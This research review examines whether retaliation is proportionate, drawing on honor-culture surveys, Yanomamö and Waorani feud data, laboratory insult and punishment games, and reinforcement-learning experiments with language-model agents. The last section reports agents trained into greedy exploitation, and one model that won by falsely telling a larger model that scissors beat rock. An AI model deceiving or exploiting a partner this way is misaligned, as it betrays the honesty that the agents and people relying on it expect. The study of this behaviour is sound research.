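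A survey of students in Mexico and Costa Rica came closer to measuring what people consider proportionate. In *Farmers, herders, and fishers*, Figueredo, Tal and colleagues described people who took revenge and asked whether they had done more or less than they should have. In one story, a drunk bumps into John's wife and John hits him. In another, a stranger tries to steal John's baseball cap on a bus, and John takes it back and pushes her off the bus. The resulting scale runs from −3 (the avenger did much more than he should have) to +3 (much less).

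| Traditional economy of the region | Mexico | Costa Rica |
|---|---|---|
| Farming | −1.05 | −1.12 |
| Herding | −0.90 | −0.80 |
| Fishing | −0.69 | −0.94 |

Students in all six places thought, on average, that the avengers had gone too far. Those from herding regions were only about a fifth of a point more lenient than those from farming regions, on a scale spanning six points. If the herding regions have a culture of honor, it has at most made their students object slightly less to disproportionate revenge.

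Even that small difference has another possible explanation. Both farming samples came from universities in capital cities, Mexico City and San José, and none of the others did. Students in a capital may disapprove of revenge because they live near working courts and police, not because their ancestors farmed. Figueredo and colleagues list two other limitations. Their respondents were all students, and the study measured attitudes instead of behavior.

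Nisbett and Cohen had expected hunter-gatherers to have no culture of honor, because they own too little to be worth robbing. Figueredo and colleagues argue that settled fishing communities differ because their waters are valuable and too large to watch, so a reputation for retaliating might keep poachers away. Students from the fishing towns were at least as tolerant of revenge as the herding students. This suggests that a culture of honor depends on having something that is hard to guard, such as livestock or fishing waters.

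But people can guard such a resource without great violence. Lobster fishermen in Maine, another of their examples, divided the coast into territories, and newcomers who set traps in the wrong one could expect the local "harbor gang" to cut the traps loose. This takes away what the intruder hoped to gain without hurting anyone.

### Yanomamö killers and their families

None of this shows whether revenge benefited the people who took it. Anthropologists have tried to find out by counting men's wives and children, most famously among the Yanomamö, some 15,000 people who lived in about 200 independent villages on the border of Venezuela and Brazil. They had no formal laws or judges. In *Life Histories, Blood Revenge, and Warfare in a Tribal Population*, Chagnon (1988) estimated that violence caused about 30% of deaths among adult men in the region he studied.

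A Yanomamö man who has taken part in a killing goes through a purification ritual, so his neighbors know who the killers are. In 12 villages, Chagnon counted 137 living killers, including 44% of all men aged 25 or older. Most had taken part in only one killing, but one man had taken part in 16. Chagnon compared the killers with the 243 other men aged 20 or older.

| Estimated age | Wives, killers | Wives, other men | Children, killers | Children, other men |
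|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20–24 | 0.80 | 0.13 | 1.00 | 0.18 |
| 25–30 | 0.93 | 0.53 | 1.57 | 0.86 |
| 31–40 | 1.14 | 0.97 | 2.83 | 2.02 |
| Over 40 | 2.09 | 1.17 | 6.99 | 4.19 |
| All ages | 1.63 | 0.63 | 4.91 | 1.59 |

In the bottom row, killers have three times as many children as other men, but much of that difference comes from age. More than half of the killers were over 40, while most of the other men were under 31. The rates in the table imply that the other men would have had about 3.0 children each if they had been as old as the killers. Killers had 4.9, so adjusting for age reduces their advantage from about 200% to about 60%. The remaining gap is large, but Chagnon had to estimate everyone's age, and his oldest category includes both men of 45 and men of 70.

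Age was one of the anthropologist Brian Ferguson's objections, according to Traditions of Conflict's *Yanomami Warfare*. Another was that killers were more often headmen. Chagnon's own description makes the second objection serious, because every headman in the study had killed and headmen usually had several wives. A man might therefore have both had many wives and joined raids because he led a large family. Chagnon found that killers did not come disproportionately from the largest descent groups, but that doesn't separate leaders from followers within a group.

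In *History Explanation and War among the Yanomami* (2015), Ferguson also disputes that competition for wives drove Yanomamö warfare and that the Yanomamö were untouched by the outside world. He cites the Yanomami shaman Davi Kopenawa, who said that fights over women usually don't kill anyone.

The table also leaves out men who had died. If many men died trying to become killers, the survivors' large families would be weak evidence that trying was wise. Chagnon answered that few recent victims seemed to have been killers, since most of the men among them were under 30. But a young man who died on his first raid, before killing anybody, would not have counted as a killer. The victims' ages therefore can't rule out that raiding was very risky and that Chagnon saw mainly the men who had succeeded.

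Whether a man has killed someone is also not a measure of his vengefulness. Most victims died in revenge raids, but some were killed out of jealousy within a village. Chagnon wrote that it was unclear how much of the killers' success came from their willingness to avenge relatives. He thought killers also tended to be ambitious, and ambition makes a man attractive as a husband in other ways.

### Whether revenge kept relatives safe

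Chagnon also looked for a deterrent effect. If killers frightened off enemies, they should have lost fewer close relatives to violence than other men, but they had lost about as many. He suggested two reasons why this comparison might miss an effect. When a village splits, a killer's relatives may end up too far away for him to protect. And if his reputation does protect the people around him, it also protects the families of men who never killed anyone.

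The better evidence for deterrence comes from one village. In January 1965, raiders killed its headman, and for about a year the demoralized villagers refused to take revenge. They took refuge with neighbors, who concluded that they were cowards, seduced their women openly and took several by force. The villagers regained their independence only after they began a series of raids. The theory of reputation predicts this pattern, including the new offenders who appear once a group fails to respond. But although the villagers had lost their standing in about a year, they were still attacking the group that killed the headman ten years later, when it lived almost four days' walk away.

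The later raids are hard to justify as deterrence. Somebody could argue that they deterred other neighbors, but the villagers kept the headman's ashes for those ten years so that the women could drink some before each raid and fill the men with anger. That looks more like vengefulness than a calculation about future attacks, though the two may have led to the same decisions.

### The Waorani

The Waorani of eastern Ecuador are the best comparison. Over 40% of their deaths came from raids between their own bands, according to Peaceful Societies, a university website. Live Science's *Lessons from Earth's Most Murderous People* reports that only about 500 Waorani were left by the time outsiders made lasting contact in 1958.

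For *Life histories, blood revenge, and reproductive success among the Waorani of Ecuador* (2009), Beckerman and colleagues interviewed 121 elders and reconstructed every raid in the lives of 95 warriors. The more aggressive warriors had less reproductive success than the milder ones. The team designed the study with the criticisms of Chagnon in mind. Beckerman explains in *Warriors do not always get the girl* (2009) that the sample included dead men as well as living ones, which avoids comparing men at different points in their lives.

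The researchers suggest that the spacing of raids may explain why the two peoples differ. According to Penn State's summary, the Yanomamö, unlike the Waorani, had peaceful periods between rounds of revenge. A fierce reputation helps a man more if he then has some quiet years to marry and raise children. A Waorani warrior was more likely to face the next raid before he could benefit from the last one. This explanation is plausible, but comparing two societies can't confirm it, because they also differ in many other ways.

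The team later questioned whether the number of raids a man joined is a good measure of his ferocity, according to *Waorani Warfare*, the School for Advanced Research's account of a 2011 seminar. A man could go on many raids because his relatives expected him to. The account also states the result more cautiously, saying that men who raided more had no advantage, rather than that they had a disadvantage.

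The two studies also make different comparisons. Chagnon asked whether men who had killed did better than men who had not, while Beckerman and colleagues asked whether very active warriors did better than less active ones. Both findings could be true of one society if retaliating sometimes benefited a man but being the fiercest did not. Chagnon could have tested this, since he knew how many killings each man had taken part in, but his table groups men with one killing together with men who had as many as 16. There is a hint of what happened to the most aggressive Waorani. *When cooperation begets cooperation* notes that two men took part in or provoked the vast majority of the raids until others killed them in revenge.

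### Rules inside a feud

It isn't obvious why feuding families often don't answer one death with ten, though they could. *Honor and Violence* (Thrasher and Handfield, 2018) offers an explanation based on a model of shops that start price wars to scare off competitors. Outsiders can't tell whether a family is tough or would rather give in. A single failure to retaliate reveals that the family is weak and invites further attacks. Even weak families therefore fight back until they expect few future challenges.

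A revenge killing repairs the avengers' reputation and damages the other family's, so the other family then has to respond. Only one family at a time has a reputation to repair. Thrasher and Handfield argue that this is why the families take turns attacking and a feud can go on for years without growing. If the families were fighting over land, the violence would be more likely to develop into open war or die out.

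This explains why families take turns retaliating better than it explains how severe each response is. The model treats retaliation as a single act of fixed severity, so a family cannot kill two people to remove all doubt. The limits on severity come from what honor requires besides courage. Thrasher and Handfield point out that honor societies fear a "mad dog" as much as a coward, and that prison gangs forbid their members to use violence without permission because unplanned fights cause trouble for everyone else. A man can therefore lose his reputation for honor by retaliating too harshly.

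The Yanomamö had detailed limits on quarrels within a village. Chagnon describes increasingly dangerous kinds of fights: shouting matches, duels in which men pound each other's chests or slap each other's sides, fights with clubs, fights with axes and machetes, and finally shooting arrows. Only shooting arrows was meant to kill. A man whose wife had been unfaithful could answer the insult in public without killing anyone. Some fights still ended in a death, and then the village split in two and the halves began raiding each other.

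In Yanomamö raids between villages, the avengers usually killed one or two people, which is close to a life for a life, though they occasionally killed ten or more. They were much less careful about whom they killed than about how many. On the eve of a raid, the warriors made an effigy of the man they most wanted dead, but they usually shot the first man they met. Chagnon notes that many other societies have rules about which of a killer's relatives an avenger may target, but that Yanomamö customs were less specific.

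The threat of revenge against any member of a family may deter attacks if the family can restrain its hotheads. Thrasher and Handfield describe how prison gangs answer for the acts of all their members, which gives each gang a reason to control its own people. But this works only if the avengers identify the right group, and the Yanomamö often couldn't. They blamed nearly every infant's death on sorcery by enemy shamans, and a bereaved village that killed a visitor in return could start a long war. The other village hadn't caused the death, so even the harshest retaliation couldn't prevent the next one.

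*Are some cultures more mind-minded in their moral judgements than others?* reports that in many societies with blood revenge, a victim's family may avenge a killing in kind even if it was accidental or in self-defence. Like tit-for-tat, this rule limits retaliation to the harm done but applies even when the harm was a mistake.

In many societies, the two families may negotiate a payment instead of continuing the feud. The payment preserves part of the deterrent because the offender's family loses something, and the victim's family can accept it without losing a member to retaliation. This ends the feud only if their neighbors consider it honorable to accept payment. If the neighbors see it as weakness, a family that accepts has as much reason to fear new attacks as one that does nothing.

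The Waorani show how far revenge can go when little restrains it. *Rage, Revenge, and Religion*, by Boster, Yost and Peeke, includes an account of a raid in which the attackers killed "two hands of people" (ten), some of them toddlers. The attackers may have had a strategic reason to kill the children, who could have grown up to take revenge, but by either measure of proportion the raid would be an excessive response to one death. The paper also reports that the Waorani language has no word for revenge killing. A people can evidently fight ruinous feuds without an explicit code of revenge, and the lack of one may even make such feuds easier, since a code can set a point at which revenge must end.

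Honor norms therefore affect the lower and upper ends of the severity scale differently, so it is misleading to ask only whether they raise severity or cap it. At the lower end, they push people to respond. A Yanomamö man who kept dropping out of raids because he had "stepped on a thorn" became known as a coward, and other men started pursuing his wife. Upper limits came from more specific customs about weapons, targets and payment, and some societies had far more of these than others. The Yanomamö also let men with close kin in an enemy village stay home from raids on it without losing honor.

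The worldwide data can't show which of these influences is stronger. Cao and colleagues found that groups with a herding past had more conflict deaths in total, but more frequent clashes would produce that result even if every response were proportionate. In one event description they quote, soldiers killed a young man from a herding group for looting, and his companions responded with clearly disproportionate force, killing six police officers and four soldiers. They chose this description to illustrate how they identified revenge, so it may not be typical. Researchers could measure proportion directly by using such descriptions to compare the deaths in each attack with the deaths in the response.

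Some people inside these feuds thought they needed an outside authority. In 1987, Chagnon met a young Yanomamö man who had learned about the police while training as a nurse in the territorial capital. Many of the man's close relatives had died violently, and others had killed to avenge them. He had asked the governor to send law and police to the villages so that his people could stop their wars of revenge.

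## Laboratory experiments on provoked people

In a laboratory, researchers can insult or cheat everyone in the same way and measure what they do next, which lets them test whether two groups of people respond differently to the same provocation. Records of feuds can't show this, because no two real provocations are alike. Cohen, Nisbett and colleagues ran such experiments in *Insult, Aggression, and the Southern Culture of Honor* (1996) to find out whether Southerners react more strongly to an insult, as the region's homicide rates suggest.

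### Insulted students

They ran three experiments with white male students at the University of Michigan, and counted as Southern anyone who had lived in the South for at least six years. Each student had to carry a form down a narrow corridor, past the researchers' accomplice, who was working at a filing cabinet. As randomly chosen students came back, the accomplice slammed the drawer, bumped them with his shoulder and called each one an "asshole", but he let the others pass without incident.

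In the first experiment, 83 students then finished a story in which a man keeps making passes at another man's fiancée. In the second, 173 students gave saliva samples before and after the walk. In the third, 148 students met another accomplice, 6 feet 3 inches tall and 250 pounds, who walked straight at them where the corridor had room for only one person.

| | Southern, insulted | Southern, not insulted | Northern, insulted | Northern, not insulted |
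|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ended the story with violence or a threat | 75% | 20% | 41% | 55% |
| Rise in cortisol, a stress hormone | 79% | 42% | 33% | 39% |
| Rise in testosterone | 12% | 4% | 6% | 4% |
| Distance at which they gave way to the large man | 37 inches | 108 inches | 59 inches | 75 inches |

Southerners who were insulted in front of a witness also expected the witness to think them less manly, though their opinion of themselves didn't change.

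On many other measures, the insult affected Southerners no differently from Northerners. It did not make them see more anger in photographs of faces, complete more words in a hostile way ("gun" instead of "gum"), volunteer for stronger electric shocks or boast more about drinking and fast driving. They also did not expect more fights in scenes where it was unclear whether anyone had given offense. Cohen and colleagues concluded that an insult makes Southerners hostile only in situations that involve honor and have real consequences for their standing. This is plausible, but for some of these measures they proposed it only after seeing the results.

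The corridor result is statistically the clearest. The hormone results are weaker than they look because Cohen and colleagues compared the insulted Southerners with the other three groups combined. Based on their published averages and spreads, the difference between insulted and uninsulted Southerners could be due to chance for both hormones. In the story test, much of the contrast comes from the uninsulted Southerners, who wrote far fewer violent endings than the uninsulted Northerners.

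None of the students had a chance to retaliate against the man who insulted them. The insulted Southerners gave way at three feet instead of nine to a stranger who had done nothing to them, which harmed nobody. The experiments therefore show that an insult made Southern students readier for a confrontation, even with someone who hadn't insulted them. They don't show how severely the students would have retaliated, and Cohen and colleagues warn against treating the experiments as a direct analogy to homicide.

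If Southerners react to protect their reputation, an insult in front of witnesses should also affect them more than a private one. Cohen and colleagues predicted this effect but did not find it. They suspected that the witnesses mattered little to the students, who would never see them again.

They also wanted someone to repeat the work at a Southern university, since being a minority in Michigan may have made the Southerners there touchier. In Replication Index's *Social Psychology Textbook audiT* (2019), the psychologist Ulrich Schimmack said he knew of no replication of any of the three experiments and considered the corridor result the only one with clear statistical support.

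An experiment on 42 male train travelers in the Netherlands is fairly close to a replication. An accomplice bumped into half of them and made a degrading remark. Among the insulted men, those who held strongly to honor norms were angrier and less fearful than those who didn't. This supports a link between honor norms and anger, which Cohen and colleagues had found only in their first experiment. But only about 21 men were insulted, and the experiment compared individuals rather than regions.

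### Escalation without a grudge

People can also return more than they received even when honor is not a concern. In *Two Eyes for an Eye* (2003), Shergill, Bays and colleagues had six pairs take turns pressing on each other's finger. A motor started the exchange by pressing on one person's finger with 0.25 newtons of force, about the weight of 25 grams. The researchers had told each person to return exactly the force they had just felt, and neither knew the other's instructions.

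The force grew by 38% per turn on average. Over eight turns it rose by 3.2 newtons, to more than ten times the starting force. Six pairs are too few to estimate the rate precisely, but the increase was significant within every pair.

To find the cause, the researchers tested 12 more people individually. A motor pressed on each person's left finger, and they tried to reproduce the force by pressing on that finger with their right one. They consistently pressed too hard. They were much more accurate when they used a joystick to control the motor instead. Shergill and colleagues' explanation is that the brain predicts the sensations caused by the body's own movements and filters part of them out, so a force people produce themselves feels about half as strong as the same force from outside. Two people trading blows can therefore each believe the other is hitting harder.

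A small, steady error and a rule of matching what you receive are enough to make retaliation exceed the harm. Pressure against exploitation isn't required, since nobody in this experiment had cheated anyone or stood to gain by pressing hard. If two parties each overrate the harm they suffer by 10% and repay it in full, the tenth reply will be 2.6 times as harmful as the original offence. Forgiveness helps here too. If the overshoot is proportional to the force, the pairs could have kept the exchange level by aiming for about 72% of the force they felt.

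The filtering applies to the sense of touch, so it can't explain why people overreact to an insult or a theft. A program that reads its own losses and the other side's from the same accounts wouldn't have this bias, though it might misjudge harm in other ways.

### Punishing the punisher

Economists study retaliation over money with the public goods game. Typically, four players each receive 20 units and decide how many to put into a common pool. Each unit in the pool pays 0.4 to every player, so the group as a whole gains 0.6, but the contributor loses 0.6. Players who keep their own units while sharing in the pool are called free riders. If players can pay to reduce one another's earnings, many punish free riders, and contributions usually rise.

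Most punishment experiments prevented the punished player from hitting back. Nikiforakis (2008), in *Punishment and counter-punishment in public good games*, added a stage in which players learned who had punished them and could retaliate. Players retaliated for about a quarter of all punishments. Cooperators became less willing to punish free riders, cooperation broke down, and groups earned less than groups that could not punish at all.

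Nikiforakis's 2004 draft of the study also reports how severe the replies were when players met new partners every period. Each punishment point took away a tenth of the target's earnings from the pool stage. In 55% of replies, players used exactly as many points as they had received, and in 13% they used more. Most punishments went unanswered, so only about 3% of all punishments drew a harsher reply. Measured by harm, these players rarely retaliated excessively, although the rising price of additional points may have deterred them.

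The draft also reports average contributions of between 2.5 and 6.8 units in the three sessions with counter-punishment, compared with 10.4 in a session where nobody could hit back. The players in that session were more cooperative to begin with, contributing 6.9 units even without punishment, so the comparison somewhat overstates how much counter-punishment reduced contributions.

Nikiforakis allowed only one reply, so a feud could not develop. *I Dare You to Punish Me* (Fehl, Sommerfeld and colleagues, 2012) allowed five rounds of punishment after each contribution decision. Its 96 students started with €20 each and played three times, always in new groups of four. Each could put €1 or nothing into the pool. Then every 10 cents a player spent on punishment took 30 cents from the target, up to €3 per target in each round. Everybody saw who had punished whom.

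The researchers counted a vendetta whenever one player punished another, the other punished back, and the first punished again. They observed 71, about one per group in each period. The vendettas lasted almost four rounds on average, and nearly half ended only because the rounds ran out.

The share of players who contributed rose from 48% in the first period to 72% in the third, but players lost far more money than cooperation could have gained them. If nobody had contributed or punished, each player would have kept €20, and perfect cooperation would have added only €1.80. The average player earned €13.41. Players who took part in vendettas averaged €10.44, and even those who stayed out averaged only €17.05.

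These figures imply that punishment by other players cost the average player about €1.90 per period. A free rider gained only 60 cents by not contributing, so a total fine of 90 cents would have made free riding unprofitable. The punishment was clearly more than deterrence required, especially since most players were not free riders.

Players lost so much because they kept retaliating, and because punishment could take far more from a player than was at stake in the game itself. Their replies did not grow ever harsher. Heavier punishments drew heavier replies, but the model that Fehl and colleagues fitted to the data implies that the typical reply was smaller than the punishment it answered. Even a maximum punishment of ten units would typically have drawn no more than about five in return, counting players who didn't reply at all.

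### When feuds start

Groups in other experiments hardly feuded. In *Altruistic punishment and the threat of feuds* (Nikiforakis and Engelmann, 2011), a new round of punishment began only if someone had punished in the last one and players could still afford to continue. Fehl and colleagues put the number of vendettas in that experiment at 0.03 per group, compared with about one in their own. They suggest that players held back because an opponent could spend all his remaining money on a single act of revenge.

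Players punished free riders much less when feuds could carry over from one period to the next. With less punishment, cooperation and earnings gradually fell below those of groups in which nobody could retaliate for being punished.

*In the long-run we are all dead* (Engelmann and Nikiforakis, 2012) then tested whether punishment would benefit groups if they had more time. In the experiment, 120 students played for 30 periods in fixed groups of four, with ten groups under each set of rules.

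| Per player and period | No punishment | Punishment without replies | Punishment with unlimited replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contribution, out of 20 | 5.2 | 13.5 | 12.6 |
| Punishment points given, second half | none | 0.29 | 0.80 |
| Earnings, second half | 22.7 | 27.7 | 24.3 |

Players contributed about as much whether or not others could retaliate, but they earned significantly more than players in games without punishment only when retaliation was impossible. Behavior varied widely between groups. Feuding was mostly confined to two of the ten groups that could retaliate freely, and those two accounted for most of the continued punishment.

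Whether punishment starts a feud depends partly on whether the target thinks it is fair. In the experiment by Fehl and colleagues, 23% of contributors' punishments of free riders led to a vendetta, compared with about half of punishments when a free rider punished a contributor or the two had made the same choice. Nikiforakis, Noussair and Wilkening (2012), in *Normative conflicts and feuds*, let some players benefit more from the pool than others to create reasonable disagreement about what each owed. Punishment was then much more likely to set off a feud, and the losses from feuding cancelled everything the group gained from cooperating.

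Talking seems to prevent much of the damage. Andrighetto and colleagues found that groups whose members could communicate contributed and earned more, whether or not they could punish back. They saw no sign that counter-punishment lowered cooperation compared with earlier results from games without it. Unlike Nikiforakis's players, theirs kept the same identifying numbers throughout, so each could trace what the others had done.

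Pairs feuded less than groups. Fehl and colleagues also had 42 students play a prisoner's dilemma with five rounds of punishment, and observed only 12 vendettas in 105 pairings. Players in pairs could punish only at a fixed 50 cents, so the comparison with groups is inexact. But a player who faces only one other person can answer a defection by defecting, without hurting bystanders, and so has less need for a separate punishment.

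Punishment may do little to increase cooperation in pairs. *The Effect of Power Asymmetries on Cooperation and Punishment* (Bone, Wallace and colleagues, 2015) found that defectors were most likely to start cooperating if their partner cooperated. Adding punishment brought no further benefit, and in some conditions it made the target more likely to defect and to retaliate. The review *Punishment* cites evidence that defectors sometimes respond to light punishment but not to harsh punishment. It also warns that most experiments in which punishment helped did not allow retaliation, and that journals may have favored positive results.

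### Matching the offence or preventing the next one

How much people retaliate depends partly on what they are trying to achieve. The psychologists Kevin Carlsmith and John Darley tried to separate deterrence from retribution by having people choose sentences for offenders in short descriptions of crimes. A person who punishes to deter should choose a harsher sentence when a crime is hard to detect. People chose harsher sentences for more serious crimes, but the chance of detection made little difference, even though they said they supported deterrence.

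People who punish according to what offenders deserve will punish more than deterrence requires when offenders are easy to identify, and may punish too little to deter when they are hard to identify. A sense of what an offender deserves can therefore restrain retaliation as well as prompt it. However, the participants were judging strangers' crimes, and someone who has just suffered an offence may be less measured.

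Games in which players never meet again test the motives of the injured party more directly, because punishing cannot protect the punisher later. In the experiment by Fehl and colleagues, players learned in the first period that there were five rounds of punishment. In each of the next two periods, ten of the 96 players spent heavily in the fifth round, about 90 cents each, largely to avenge earlier punishments, though they knew they would never meet the same people again. Many had apparently delayed their revenge until nobody could punish them in return, to keep themselves safe.

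People who suffered no injustice also take revenge of this kind. *Third-party punishment and counter-punishment in one-shot interactions* (2014) describes a three-person game in which an outsider could punish selfish behavior. Many people were willing to take revenge on the outsider, even though they would not meet again. The threat of revenge made outsiders much less willing to punish but didn't make anyone behave more selfishly.

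Nikiforakis attributed counter-punishment in the laboratory partly to strategy and partly to a desire to return the punishment. In an article by the Association for Psychological Science, the psychologist Mario Gollwitzer says that taking revenge generally has a low chance of satisfying the avenger.

These findings don't rule out deterrence as the reason people have such motives. People eat because they are hungry, without working out how much energy they need, yet hunger evolved because it kept their ancestors fed. The desire for revenge could likewise have evolved because of its deterrent effect. In commitment models, a vengeful preference deters because its holder doesn't consider whether revenge is worthwhile. In *Revenge*, a review of research across several fields, Jackson, Choi and Gelfand (2019) similarly argue that revenge has a logic and that the research they review shows why it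 evolved. They also note that individual acts of revenge take place within larger cultural systems, so evolution need not explain all the differences between societies.

The reply is reasonable, but it explains why people want revenge better than it explains how much they want. A motive that evolved to deter could produce too much retaliation, too little or about the right amount in a given case, depending on how far conditions have changed. The reply would gain support if revenge varied with circumstances that once affected deterrence, such as an audience or the offender's chance to strike again, but the evidence is mixed. Southern students reacted no more strongly to a public insult than to a private one, and players took revenge in the last round, when it could no longer deter anyone. However, people did respond to the danger of a counterattack, which would have mattered in any feud.

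### Small stakes and long histories

Laboratory games may overstate how readily people retaliate in real life, because a player pays only 10 cents to take 30 cents from a stranger, whereas an avenger in a feud risks his life. The games may also understate it, because an anonymous student has no family to protect and no neighbors who will call him a coward.

People may also bring habits from daily life into the laboratory. Most of them deal repeatedly with the same colleagues and neighbors, so fighting back may be a sensible habit that they fail to drop during an experiment. If so, revenge among strangers is weaker evidence of vengefulness. But this explanation doesn't fit the players who waited for the fifth round, because they had noticed that the game was about to end and took advantage of that.

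People's responses can also change. In the experiment by Fehl and colleagues, 80% of the players who punished at all retaliated in the first period, but only 42% did in the third. Willingness to retaliate can evidently weaken within an hour once people see how it affects their earnings, although the two feuding groups in Melbourne still had not stopped retaliating after 20 periods.

The larger problem is that these experiments don't control what their adult participants experienced beforehand. The games measure how people with unknown histories respond to provocation, and the insult experiments compare people from two regions that differ in far more than exposure to theft. To test whether exploitation itself makes people retaliate excessively, researchers would have to randomly assign some people to long experience with cheats and others to honest partners, then compare how severely both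 groups treat someone new. Even that would show only what people can learn in a few hours or weeks, not how a childhood in a feuding village or many generations of selection might affect them.

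## Experiments that train artificial agents against exploiters

Researchers can control an artificial agent's past experience, which they can't do with the people who take part in laboratory studies and whose past they often can't see. In most training experiments, several agents play the same game many times, and reinforcement learning makes each agent more likely to repeat actions that earned it more reward. The researchers don't have to add exploiters, because every agent meets them as soon as the others learn that cheating earns more reward.

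### Plain learners end up greedy

Plain reinforcement learning treats the other players as fixed parts of the environment, even when those players are learning too. In 1996, Tuomas Sandholm and Robert Crites trained small neural networks this way in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. The networks tended to end up always defecting, as Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues recount in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025).

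In 2018, Jakob Foerster and colleagues got a different result with LOLA (Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness). Two LOLA learners training together in the prisoner's dilemma arrived at tit-for-tat. An ordinary learner calculates which change in its own behavior would raise its score if the other player stayed the same. A LOLA learner also calculates how its behavior will affect the other player's next learning step, and favors behavior that steers that step to its own advantage, which researchers call opponent shaping.

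*Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025) points out that LOLA has to know the other player's learning rule and considers only the immediate effect on that player's learning. Its computing needs also grow with the square of the number of parameters, which makes it impractical for language models.

Language models might not need such a method, because they have already absorbed human norms from text and from later training. To find out, Piche and colleagues trained models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families with plain reinforcement learning. They used three games of ten rounds each:

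- In the prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation earns 3 points each and mutual defection 1 each. A player who defects on a cooperator gets 5, and the cooperator gets nothing.
- In Split No-Comm, two players divide ten hats, ten books and ten balls. An item is worth either 1 or 10 points to a player, and both know each other's values. They state their claims at the same time, and if the claims to an item add up to more than ten, they share it in proportion to what they claimed. Cooperating means leaving an item to the player who values it more.
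- In Trust-and-Split, they divide ten coins. Each player draws rock, paper or scissors in private, and coins are worth 10 points to the player with the winning hand and 1 to the other. The players exchange messages before they make their claims.

In every game and for every family of models, average rewards ended at the level of greedy play. In the prisoner's dilemma, all the models started out more cooperative than that but lost that extra cooperation during training. In Split No-Comm, agents learned to claim everything, including items they valued less. In Trust-and-Split, they honestly told each other their hands and then claimed all the coins.

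These agents are bad partners because they always defect out of greed, but they don't retaliate, so training among exploiters did not lead to excessive retaliation here. The much simpler learners that Wolfe and Plotkin simulated began in a similar way, losing their forgiveness because they were learning to exploit.

A plain learner can also exploit a larger model. Piche and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model against GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI that ran at low reasoning effort and did not learn during the experiment. After about 50 training steps, the smaller model began to win at the larger one's expense, partly by telling it that scissors beat rock and that the smaller model should therefore get the coins. A learner found much the same weakness in GPT-5 nano, in a single run.

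### How Advantage Alignment rewards reciprocity

To train agents that cooperate without being easy to exploit, Piche and colleagues adapted Advantage Alignment, an opponent-shaping method that Duque and colleagues had developed for small networks. The method changes one quantity in ordinary training, the advantage, which is how much better an agent does from a given round on than it would on average from the same position. Training makes moves with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

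Let A₁(t) be agent 1's advantage in round t and A₂(t) agent 2's. Ordinary training weights agent 1's move in round t by A₁(t). Advantage Alignment weights it by

A₁(t) + βγ · A₂(t) · [γA₁(t−1) + γ²A₁(t−2) + γ³A₁(t−3) + …].

The sum in brackets measures how well agent 1 has been doing, with recent rounds counting most. β sets the strength of the added term, and γ, a number slightly below 1, sets how quickly older rounds lose weight. Training favors moves that help agent 2 when agent 1 has been doing well (a positive sum) and moves that hurt agent 2 when agent 1 has been doing badly (a negative sum).

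In the prisoner's dilemma, the researchers set β to 0.5 and γ to 0.9. Suppose Alice's advantage in the last round was −2 and her earlier advantages were zero. Her discounted past advantages then sum to −1.8. If she now defects and this gives Bob an advantage of −3, the added term is 0.5 × 0.9 × (−3) × (−1.8), or about 2.4. Training therefore adds about 2.4 to what the defection was worth to her. If her last advantage had been +2, it would have subtracted about 2.4.

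The training rule itself rewards an agent for hurting its partner after a bad spell, so exploitation is not the only source of the retaliation the agent learns. The rule also sets no clear limit on retaliation. The sum reflects how badly agent 1 did, whoever was at fault, and with γ at 0.9 a loss from nine rounds ago still counts 43% as much as one from the last round. However, later good rounds can cancel an old loss, and the ordinary term A₁(t) falls if retaliation starts a feud that leaves agent 1 worse off.

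Piche and colleagues also found that training could go wrong if β was too large. The added term multiplies one player's advantage by the other's, so it is positive when both are negative. Agents could therefore increase the term by making their own results worse, which means that too large a β can reward mutual harm. The researchers used the smallest β that reliably moved training away from greed in each game.

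The agents trained against copies of themselves. Before each game, there was a 50% chance that the opponent would be drawn from a buffer of earlier versions instead of being the latest one. Without the buffer, agents in Split No-Comm ended up greedy and earned 83 points a round instead of 111. But varied opponents alone did not teach the agents to reciprocate. When the researchers kept the buffer and set β to zero, every run ended in greed.

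Training with this method requires the other agent's advantages, and therefore its rewards. A company that trained its agent against outsiders could not observe those rewards. Once trained, the agent needs only the information that any player has.

### Results against greedy and cooperative players

The table shows the Qwen model's average points per round across eight training runs. The cooperators and greedy agents in Split No-Comm follow fixed rules. In Trust-and-Split, both are models that the researchers trained, the cooperators to maximize the players' combined reward and the greedy agents to maximize their own.

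| Players | Split No-Comm | Trust-and-Split |
|---|---|---|
| Two Advantage Alignment agents | 109.8 each | 41.6 each |
| Advantage Alignment agent and cooperator | 134 and 102.7 | 44.9 and 37.1 |
| Advantage Alignment agent and greedy agent | 82.0 and 86.5 | 26.2 and 30.0 |
| Cooperator and greedy agent | 68.3 and 141.7 | 17.5 and 50.6 |
| Two greedy agents | 82.5 each | 27.5 each |

In Split No-Comm, a greedy agent earns 59 more points a round against a cooperator than against another greedy agent, but only 4 more against an Advantage Alignment agent. In the prisoner's dilemma, the trained agents cooperated with each other and with cooperators, and lost only the first round to a player who always defected. An untrained model that the researchers told to play tit-for-tat did the same in the prisoner's dilemma, but did not cooperate robustly in the other two games.

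The trained agents also earned more than the cooperators they met, which looks like exploitation, but two of the eight runs had failed and produced greedy agents. In Split No-Comm, those two runs alone would account for more than half of what the cooperators lost. The method's success may also depend on the model, since all three runs with another model, Olmo 3, broke down in training.

In a harder test, the researchers stopped training the Advantage Alignment agents and trained a plain learner against them. The learner came to cooperate, so the agents retaliated enough to deter defection. This test can't detect excessive retaliation, because a partner that never forgave a defection would also have made cooperation the learner's best choice.

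### What happens after a single defection

The scores in the table don't measure how forgiving the agents are either, because tit-for-tat and grim trigger differ only when the other player defects and then cooperates again. Piche and colleagues show a few such games, but they did not systematically measure whether cooperation recovers or add execution errors. The models choose their moves partly at random, so some accidental defections probably happened in training, but nobody controlled how many.

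In the prisoner's dilemma example, Bob defects in round 2, Alice defects in round 3, and both cooperate from round 4. Bob gains 2 points by defecting, and Alice loses 3. Her defection then takes 3 points from him, which equals her loss but is one and a half times the 2 points that deterrence requires.

In the Split No-Comm example, Alice defects for two rounds after Bob defects once, and later returns to cooperation. On average, defecting on a cooperator in that game gains the defector 14 points and takes 59 from the victim. One round of retaliation against a partner who has returned to cooperation therefore does as much harm as the original defection, and about four times as much as deterrence requires. Two such rounds do twice the original harm and about eight times what deterrence requires.

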